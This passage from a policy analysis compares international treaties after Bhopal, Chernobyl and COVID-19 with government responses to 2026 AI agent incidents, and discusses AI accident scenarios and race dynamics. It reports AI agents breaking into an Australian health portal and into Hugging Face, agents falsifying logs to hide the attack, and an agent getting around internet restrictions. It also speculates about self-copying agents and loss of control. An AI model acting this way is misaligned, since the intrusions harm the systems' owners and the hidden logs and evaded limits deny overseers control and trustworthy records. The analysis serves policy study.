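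WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It includes duties to prevent outbreaks and strengthen health systems. Its most valuable promise is that participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to about 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. The agreement leaves the details of this exchange to an annex. It does not oblige the state of origin to compensate anyone or admit investigators.

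Governments have not finished the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and no country can sign the agreement until they do. They missed the original deadline of May 2026, and a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow before a new target of May 2027, which WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) also gives.

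Richer countries, where most of the big drug companies are, want a database that any scientist can use easily. They point out that Chinese scientists' release of the genome in January 2020 let companies design vaccines almost at once. Poorer countries remember sharing the data and then waiting for the vaccines. Some of them want a closed database, open only to users who have signed a contract with WHO, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), whose title wrongly says the treaty has been signed. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September talks demanded binding contracts with manufacturers. The negotiators were also still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, according to *WHO Member States proceed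 carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

The poorer countries have a good case, because guaranteed vaccines would give governments a reason to report outbreaks, as they did with meningitis in Africa. But contracts that slowed research on a new virus would lead to deaths everywhere, and poor countries would probably suffer the most.

### Laws after Bhopal

Bhopal changed national laws long before it changed international ones. India passed the Environment (Protection) Act in 1986, tightened its factory law in 1987, and from 1991 required companies handling dangerous substances to carry public liability insurance. In December 1986, after a smaller gas leak in Delhi, its Supreme Court ruled that a company running a hazardous business is liable for any accident and can claim no defence.

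In 1986 the United States, Union Carbide's home state, passed a law that makes companies tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they store and release. Bhopal was one reason for the law, and another was a leak in August 1985 at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, which sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress was protecting Americans from a similar accident, and the law did nothing for people living near American-owned plants abroad.

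The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, adopted its Convention on the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents in June 1993. It requires member states to identify dangerous installations, plan for emergencies and keep such plants away from homes. If a company's home state bans a substance or process because it could cause a major accident, that state must make information about the ban available to countries that import the substance or process. Only about 20 states have ratified the convention, including India but not the United States.

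### Speed of agreement and spread of harm

The treaties do not support a simple rule about where harm must fall before governments agree. The table gives the time from the start of each disaster to the first binding international rules that followed.

| Disaster | First binding rules | Time taken | Where most of the harm fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhopal | ILO convention, 1993 | 8 years 6 months | India only |
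| SARS | Health regulations, 2005 | 2 years 6 months | China and Hong Kong |
| Chernobyl | Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | 5 months | Soviet Union, with fallout across Europe |
| COVID-19 | Amended health regulations, 2024 | 4 years 5 months | worldwide |

The 1918 influenza killed people nearly everywhere but led to no treaty on influenza. When governments revised their sanitary convention in 1926, they added typhus and smallpox.

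Chernobyl and COVID-19 suggest that countries agree quickly after concentrated harm and slowly after worldwide harm, but Bhopal had the most concentrated harm and the slowest treaty. The conditions for agreement may be best in the middle, where other countries have been frightened but have not suffered a catastrophe. That is plausible, but the pattern would appear by chance one time in four, because when four disasters are ranked by how concentrated their harm was, the times to agreement fall and then rise in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements. The Rhine countries also agreed on their clean-up within a year of the Sandoz fire, though not in binding form.

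The Option Space, a newsletter, compared several disasters to judge whether an AI accident would lead to a treaty. It lists five conditions that help: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and a solution that is ready to use. An existing institution mattered in 1986, because the Soviet Union was already an IAEA member and would probably not have attended a conference called by its rivals. But WHO and the ILO also existed when they were needed, so that condition can't explain why some treaties took much longer than others. A clear cause can't explain it either, because the source of the gas at Bhopal was known.

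Having a draft ready seems to help explain how quickly new rules followed a disaster. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help in 1984 and 1985. After Chernobyl, government experts turned them into two treaties in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. The Soviet Union, the state of origin, was not resisting, since Gorbachev had already called for an international warning system on television on 14 May. WHO had begun revising the International Health Regulations before SARS, but the Pandemic Agreement started almost from nothing.

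The cost of the obligations is the strongest explanation, because it can be tested within one disaster. Chernobyl led to several treaties, and the expensive ones came later.

| Treaty | Adopted after | In force | What members have to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early notification | 5 months | 1986 | send a warning |
| Assistance | 5 months | 1987 | answer a request for help |
| Nuclear safety | 8 years | 1996 | report on their own plants and let other members question them |
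| Supplementary compensation | 11 years | 2015 | secure money for victims, including foreign ones |

The accident, the division of harm and the institution were the same for all four. The main other change by the 1990s was the end of the Soviet Union, which made it easier for Western governments to press for safer reactors in the east. If anything, that should have sped up the later treaties. Liability is still the weak point. Thirty years after the accident, the Peace Palace Library in The Hague wrote that there had been some progress but that the rules on financial responsibility seriously needed revision.

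Fukushima fits the same explanation. The 2011 accident in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The inexpensive rules already existed. Switzerland proposed an expensive one, a duty to upgrade old reactors, but the United States and Russia opposed it, so governments settled for a declaration in 2015.

Price can also explain why worldwide harm did not delay the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals. Governments agreed on it about two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The Option Space notes that DuPont, a leading producer of the chemicals, had developed profitable substitutes by then.

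How harm is divided among countries may still matter because it affects what an agreement demands of each government. Any country with a reactor could be the next state of origin or the next victim, so in 1986 a promise to send warnings burdened and benefited most governments about equally. In a pandemic, every country needs the same vaccines in the same months, and only some have the factories to make them. A promise to share vaccines is therefore hardest to keep when it is needed, and the governments that would have to share know in advance that the burden would fall on them.

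## How governments reacted to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Three weeks later hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, and on the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, both incidents were probably deviations, too small to count as loss of control. But they made governments respond to damage that an AI system had done without anyone intending it.

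The United States was the state of origin in both cases because a San Francisco company controlled the agents, regardless of where the machines were. Australia was the affected state in the first case.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance, and the website publishes statistics about its spending. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, after a senator asked for them. Most of the early dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from these documents. All dates are in Australian time.

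| Date in 2026 | Days after the breach | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | 0 | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms that the website has a weakness |
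| 19 September | 92 | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach in New York, where it is still the 23rd |
| 10 November | 144 | The government promises mandatory reporting and a regulator |
| 23 November | 157 | The government releases the documents |

The internal OpenAI agent lacked the safeguards that the company's public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then obtained both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Albanese was more cautious, saying only that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News,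 *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. The company says it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took between 29 and 40 days to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Governments that are slow to report an outbreak usually give the same reason, and it can be true. But OpenAI knew which website its agent had entered, and that was enough for a first warning. Kwon conceded that it would have been better to inform Australia with partial information.

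Australia was responsible for a smaller part of the delay. OpenAI had written to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's cybersecurity staff began to test the claim after the weekend. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email was sent. The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. It makes sense to fix a weak website before describing it in public, but officials who want to control the news would also prefer to wait.

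Hiding the breach would probably have worked. At the hearing, which Information Age also covered, Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered it without the email. The chance of discovery, p, in the earlier disclosure calculation was therefore close to zero, and a company that cared only about its own costs would have kept quiet.

OpenAI reported the breach anyway, perhaps because it thought it should. Its review had also found that its agents had affected the systems of over 100 organisations. Although one small breach would have been easy to hide, hiding a hundred would have been risky. If each of 100 organisations had only a 2% chance of noticing independently, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. By September journalists and politicians were also paying close attention to the company because of the attack on Hugging Face.

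### Australia's response

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to report it. In 1986, by contrast, Sweden had put its questions about the radiation at Forsmark to another government, the Soviet Union's.

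The Australian government set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, review other cyber incidents involving AI and consider whether anyone had committed a crime (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The taskforce would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data from at least five federal and state government websites.

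On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the people running a system did not intend. A new regulator will oversee security controls, run its own tests of AI models and impose large penalties. The government will also consider changing criminal law for serious misconduct. Computer crimes usually require a person who intended to gain access, so existing offences may not cover a break-in by an agent whose developer knew nothing about it.

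OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer whose agents have also got into other organisations' systems, told the hearing that they would welcome a reporting law. Anthropic said it had looked for incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. Both companies acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary. A duty to warn would be a small burden and would protect them from accusations that they gave notice at the wrong time. The regulator's penalties could cost them much more, and the companies may be less supportive once they see the bill that the government plans to introduce in 2027.

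These are large changes for a breach that exposed no known personal data. They came partly because Australia's government was already quarrelling with American technology companies. It had banned children under 16 from social media and refused to exempt AI developers from copyright law. According to Information Age, the breach gave the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, so it may have sped up a law rather than caused it. But Canberra does not want the companies to stay away, and its security agencies have argued that developers should train models in Australia so that the government can gain "access and influence" over them.

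### The attack on Hugging Face and other American targets

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

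Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Identifying the source took nine days from the start of the attack, compared with at least six weeks for the Medicare breach. Hundreds of agents attacking one company are much easier to notice than one agent reading files on a statistics website, so borders probably explain little of the difference.

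OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites over the summer. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the company paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing the probing. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI was dealing with several incidents that week.

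As far as anyone outside the companies knows, most of the harm from these attacks stayed in the United States. Some may have fallen abroad, since Hugging Face has users in many countries. Nobody has published enough to compare the American and foreign shares across all the incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but it has not published a list or a count by country. The public knows about at least five Australian government websites because Australia talked about them. Most of the other organisations could be American, or some could be in countries whose governments chose to say nothing. A government notified by an email to a public inbox might not know that it had been told.

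### Washington as the state of origin

The known damage was greater in the United States than in Australia, but the US government has so far relied much more on voluntary promises. In September President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI, though he said the authorities could step in when necessary. On 29 September he and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. Axios reported that month that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

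Trump's position has since become less clear. In Shenzhen in November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, or "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred term for AI.) He also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements". On 20 November he announced that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. It links the announcement to a series of US technology outages, after which Trump replaced the White House's cyber director, and does not mention the agent incidents.

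The simplest explanation for the difference is that the United States has an AI industry to protect and Australia has no leading developer of its own. France's government had a similar interest in its nuclear industry in 1986. The US administration may also have felt less need for another measure in September because it had already issued an order before the summer strengthening its oversight of the most advanced models. That order responded to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, whose release the company had limited in the spring.

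Trump also announced penalties for American companies that build data centres abroad. If he imposes them, the United States will be the state of origin of future accidents by territory as well as by control, and its government will find it harder to say that someone else is responsible.

### The alert channel with China

American and Chinese officials had been discussing an emergency channel for AI before any of these incidents. Xi supported the idea when he met President Biden in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing tends to regard any American proposal to restrict a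 technology "as being a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. After a summit in Beijing that May, China announced a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led the work on a communication channel. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about dangers such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). These talks took place while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

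The White House announced the result on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They are nearly identical, and both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. However, the subject is super intelligence in the American text and AI in the Chinese one, and the next exchange is to take place by November in the former and in November in the latter.

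Neither side said much about how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. The American document also did not name the agency that would run the channel.

The agent incidents did not prompt the channel, because the Los Angeles Times was already reporting talks about it in May. Albanese announced the Medicare breach only two days before the White House published the agreement, too late to have much effect on the text. The Hugging Face attack may have had more influence, since it had been public for two months when Bessent listed uncontrolled agents among the dangers. Neither government has publicly reported an AI incident to the other, so it is unclear whether either would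 use the channel.

Little has since become clearer about how the US and China will cooperate on AI. On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China promised more cooperation on AI in its statement. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found that no written statement after the talks included this. The reported announcements from Shenzhen gave no opening date for the alert channel.

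The rivalry between the United States and China continued throughout. In the days before the meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

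Older hotlines between the United States and China have often failed when most needed. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh write that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. A newer line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the AI channel, with technical experts at both ends and regular exchanges when nothing is wrong.

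*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) describes reports that the defence line between the two countries did help in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack and used the line to reassure it. Ruhl models his proposed AI agreement on a 1971 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. He suggests that an AI version could also cover notice of large training runs. That would probably be much harder to agree on, because training runs, unlike most accidents, are commercial and military secrets.

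### What should trigger a warning abroad

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government has to tell another. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent getting into the other country's websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh limit their proposal to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude clear attacks by one government on the other, which they think belong in other channels.

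In September the American magazine *Foreign Policy* published a broader proposal based on the response to Chernobyl. According to a summary by Mehr News, an Iranian agency, the article starts from Sweden's detection of the radiation and the notification treaty that followed within months, and calls for a similar system for AI incidents that cross borders. Governments, AI developers and the owners of large data centres would each have to appoint someone to manage incidents and give technical information to those affected.

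In the article's main example, an agent running on machines in the Persian Gulf attacks a French company. The company can see that somebody powerful has broken in through a third party's computers, but not who. The French government then has very little time to decide whether it is dealing with criminals, an experiment that got out of control or a foreign intelligence service. If it guesses wrong, it may impose sanctions or launch a cyberattack in response to an accident.

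This example shows why a warning could be more useful for AI than for Chernobyl. Swedish scientists traced the 1986 fallout to a few Soviet sites within hours, but Australia did not notice the agent in its portal. The example also shows a weakness of an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone. Australia would not have learned anything from a channel between them, and neither would France in the article's example.

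*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed set of triggers. It arranges eight criteria as a sequence of questions with three possible results. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" that governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" that no international response is necessary. Three kinds of event lead to escalation at once, even if no harm is known yet: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); and loss of control by the developer. The precedent is the WHO's requirement that governments report even one case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

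An incident outside those categories leads to escalation if it causes severe harm and several countries must work together to contain it. A near miss leads to an alert if it reveals a fault that could affect other systems. Small incidents with the same cause within a set period count as one, so a hundred minor breaches can together count as a serious event.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. One of the two alerts was for an agent that had pursued its own strategy against its developer's wishes, the case most similar to the Medicare breach. The test is limited because the same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. It also can't show how often the criteria would raise false alarms over the thousands of minor incidents it left out.

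The proposals give different answers for a breach like Medicare's, supposing that it had happened between the United States and China.

| Proposal | Trigger | Would the breach count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triolo | an agent gets into the other country's systems | yes |
| Chan | serious physical or economic harm | no |
| Karson and Koh | danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | no |
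| *Foreign Policy* | a serious incident that crosses a border | unclear |
| Gomez and colleagues | severe harm, certain dangers before any harm, or a revealing narrow escape | probably, as an alert |

A low threshold such as Triolo's trigger could have led to more than 100 separate notices if all the organisations that OpenAI notified had been in China, and officials who receive that many soon stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would have missed every incident. Grouping incidents by cause, as Gomez and colleagues suggest, seems the best solution, because a single notice could then have covered the whole series. The alert category also lets a government pass on a warning without declaring an emergency.

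Any channel between governments also depends on companies telling their own government first. Triolo thinks both countries would need laws requiring this before they could agree on a threshold. California already has such a law, SB 53, but Gomez and colleagues found that only one of its triggers, an AI system deceiving its developer to get around controls, applies before anyone has suffered harm. The Hugging Face agents' false logs might have met that condition, but the Medicare breach probably would not have. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious only if harm has occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

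Karson and Koh would set up the channel without waiting for these laws, since negotiating it will take time and a voluntary channel has few drawbacks. That is reasonable, but governments can only pass on incidents they have heard about. A reporting law would not have helped in the first weeks after the Medicare breach, when OpenAI itself did not know what its agent had done. The company now spends more than $500,000 a day on computing to have its own AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents.

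## What the cases suggest about reactions to a larger AI accident

As far as anyone knows, the AI agents that broke into Australian and American computers in 2026 didn't kill anyone or cut off anyone's electricity. People who expect a much worse accident often call it an AI Chernobyl. Some fear it and others half hope for it, and they disagree about what governments would do afterwards.

### Who expects an AI Chernobyl

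Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told the Guardian in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". According to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026), he was imagining an AI-powered attack on an energy system that stops power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period, not necessarily a nuclear accident. He thought the world could recover, and that leaders other than Trump would then pay attention. A year earlier he had said that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment", according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). He has also compared the attack on Hugging Face to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, according to Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*.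 That accident was a partial meltdown that frightened the public but released little radiation.

According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of one AI company privately told him that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is second-hand and Russell did not name the speaker, but other reporting suggests that companies are thinking along these lines. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are planning for a political backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did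 not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Neither Hinton nor the insiders explained how they arrived at their dates, so the dates deserve little weight.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, is more worried about the backlash. Its 2025 paper *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* argues that one large disaster could destroy public trust in AI and leave the United States behind its competitors. It cites a statistical analysis that linked Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. These percentages probably overstate the accidents' effect, since American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s.

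CNAS's wider argument is stronger than those figures. After Chernobyl, reactor openings fell more in democracies than elsewhere, whether or not the democracies had received much fallout. Germany closed all 17 of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan, though the accident did Germany no direct harm. If AI followed the same pattern, an accident in the United States would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, and so might an accident in China. But the pattern may not hold for AI. Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal and gas instead, while AI has no obvious substitute. Curi also notes that the world economy already depends heavily on the construction of AI infrastructure.

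Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that binding rules on AI are close to impossible at present, but that a disaster could briefly change this. They want governments to prepare draft treaties and emergency powers for AI safety institutes now, so that negotiators don't have to start from nothing. Governments agreed the 1986 conventions quickly and based them on existing guidelines, which supports this advice.

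Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude that comprehensive rules are most likely after crises that hurt all the major powers alike. Their main example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, after which most large economies adopted the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. COVID-19 also hurt all the major powers, but governments still have not finished the treaty that followed. The cost of the obligations may again explain the difference. Governments could put most of the cost of Basel III on banks, which had just needed rescuing, but the cost of sharing vaccines would fall on their own voters. After an AI accident, governments could try to put the cost on developers, but the United States and China would each worry about weakening its own developers.

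### Whether loss of control endangers every state

*The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* hold that losing control of a very powerful AI system would endanger every state. If so, rivals have a common interest in stopping. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors reach a harsher conclusion from similar premises. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how they adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

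However, a common danger may not be enough to make rivals stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race mathematically and concludes that a limited disaster would have little effect on it, because a catastrophe would harm a country equally whether it won or lost. In a simplified version, let p be the chance that whoever builds the system first keeps control of it, W the value of being first, and D the harm a catastrophe would do to each country. The loser gets nothing but still suffers the catastrophe.

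value of building first = p × W − (1 − p) × D

value if the rival builds first = −(1 − p) × D

The difference between the two is p × W, so D has dropped out. In the table, W is 100 and p is 0.9.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Neither builds | This country builds first | The rival builds first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 to each country | 0 | 40 | −50 |
| 1,000 to each country | 0 | −10 | −100 |
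| 1,000 to the builder's country only | 0 | −10 | 0 |

When the catastrophe hurts both countries, building first is better than coming second by 90, whether the harm is 500 or 1,000. A government that expects its rival to build will therefore race in both cases, even when it expects winning to leave it worse off than if neither had built. The two cases differ in what an agreement could achieve. If the harm is 500, a government does better by breaking a promise not to build (40) than by keeping it (0). If the harm is 1,000, it does better by keeping the promise, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this second situation a trust dilemma. An accident that persuaded governments to expect the greater harm would not make either of them stop alone, but it would make an agreement worth keeping.

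In the last row of the table, the catastrophe would hurt only the country that builds the system, so each government would rather let its rival take the risk, and the race slows without any agreement. Harm that falls on the state of origin discourages recklessness better than harm that everyone shares. But this assumes that losing the race does a government no harm. If a government believed that a rival in control of such a system would do it 50 units of damage, coming second would be worth −45, and it would race again.

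In another version of the model, fear of disaster speeds up the race. Suppose a government believes that it would keep control 90% of the time and its rival only 80%. Building first is then better than coming second by 140 if a catastrophe is a loss of 500, and by 190 if it is a loss of 1,000. The argument that a careful company or country should keep going in case China gets there first has this form. Hinton told Channel 4 News that this argument did not convince him and that he wanted to slow everything down (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). His doubt is reasonable, because two rivals can each believe that they are the more careful one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

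Opponents of AI treaties also object on practical grounds that neither side could check whether the other was complying. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. A catastrophe would not remove these obstacles, but it could make governments more willing to accept ways around them, such as inspections that reveal how many chips a data centre is using but not what they are computing.

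### How far an accident could travel

Software does not thin out with distance as fallout does. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it to another continent in a little over two hours. The cloud from Chernobyl took about two days to reach Sweden. Physical damage is more local. If an AI system shuts down a power grid, the direct harm falls on the people connected to that grid. The blackout of 28 April 2025, which was unrelated to AI, covered most of Spain and Portugal but hardly any of France.

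An agent can also damage foreign computers while running only on its developer's machines, in which case the developer can stop it by switching those machines off. An agent that copied itself to other computers would be more like a virus. If each copy took over a new machine every five days and lasted three days before somebody found it, the reproduction number R would be 0.6 and the outbreak would die out. If each copy lasted ten days, R would be 2 and the outbreak would grow. The largest models need expensive chips, which limits how many machines could host them, but smaller models can run on many more.

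Outsiders notice some kinds of damage more easily than others. A blackout is obvious, but Australia did not notice an AI agent reading files. Even when the damage is obvious, the cause can be obscure, because only the developer may have the records needed to explain what its system did.

The source of the damage may have no single owner. According to Curi, a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools, including models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers in a recent campaign against South Korean banks. The hacker then allegedly asked Claude Code, an American product, for help finding places to sell the data. This was a crime, but an accident could involve as many countries. Developers also cannot recall models they have published for anyone to download. Some members of the US Congress want to require a kill switch on advanced AI, but experts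 doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

The answers differ between the three kinds of accident that follow.

| | Damage confined to the developer's country | Agents spreading through foreign networks | Loss of control that spares nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does harm fall with distance? | it ends where the damaged network ends | no | no |
| Does the source copy itself? | no | yes | probably |
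| Can outsiders detect it? | the damage, but not the cause | some of them, perhaps late | perhaps too late |
| Is the cause clear? | to the developer | open to dispute | possibly never |
| Who controls the source? | one company | one company at first | nobody |
| Can anyone recall it? | yes | partly | no |

### Damage confined to the developer's country

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down electricity in part of the United States for a week. Hospitals lose power, some patients die, and no other country is more than inconvenienced. The closest older case is Bhopal, where a company's plant was the source and all the direct harm fell in one country.

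The government could not hide the blackout, but the cause would be easier to conceal. The company would have a strong reason to say little, since a full account could lead to prosecution or the end of its business. Engineers who run the grid would eventually find traces of the intrusion, so a partial account, like the Soviet delegation's explanation of Chernobyl in Vienna, is much more likely than total silence. Delay could be dangerous, because the American government might suspect China or Russia before it suspected a company in San Francisco. A quick admission would therefore matter more to the American government than to any foreign one.

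Rivals would probably offer help, as the United States did after Chernobyl and during the COVID-19 outbreak in February 2020, though some American officials also tried to benefit from the disasters. Other governments might temporarily restrict the company's products, as European countries restricted food in 1986.

It is much less clear whether a rival would slow its own AI work. The simplified model suggests that it might, because the accident would show that a builder can hurt itself. But a rival could also conclude that American companies had been careless and that its own were better. After Fukushima, China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half and then resumed. After an American AI accident, China seems most likely to pause to check its own systems and then return to the race. The American reaction to a Chinese accident is harder to judge. The government might restrict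 its own developers if voters demanded it, or it might treat the accident as a chance to pull further ahead.

The older cases give moderate support for expecting offers of help and an incomplete account of the cause. They provide very little evidence about how an accident would affect the AI race, because neither Bhopal nor Chernobyl happened during a contest in which both sides believed the winner might dominate the other.

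### Agents spreading through foreign networks

In the second accident, an agent copies itself from its developer's machines to computers in dozens of countries and disrupts hospitals, banks and ports. COVID-19 is the most similar of the major disasters, because the virus multiplied and did more harm abroad than where it started. The 2017 WannaCry attack is closer in mechanism.

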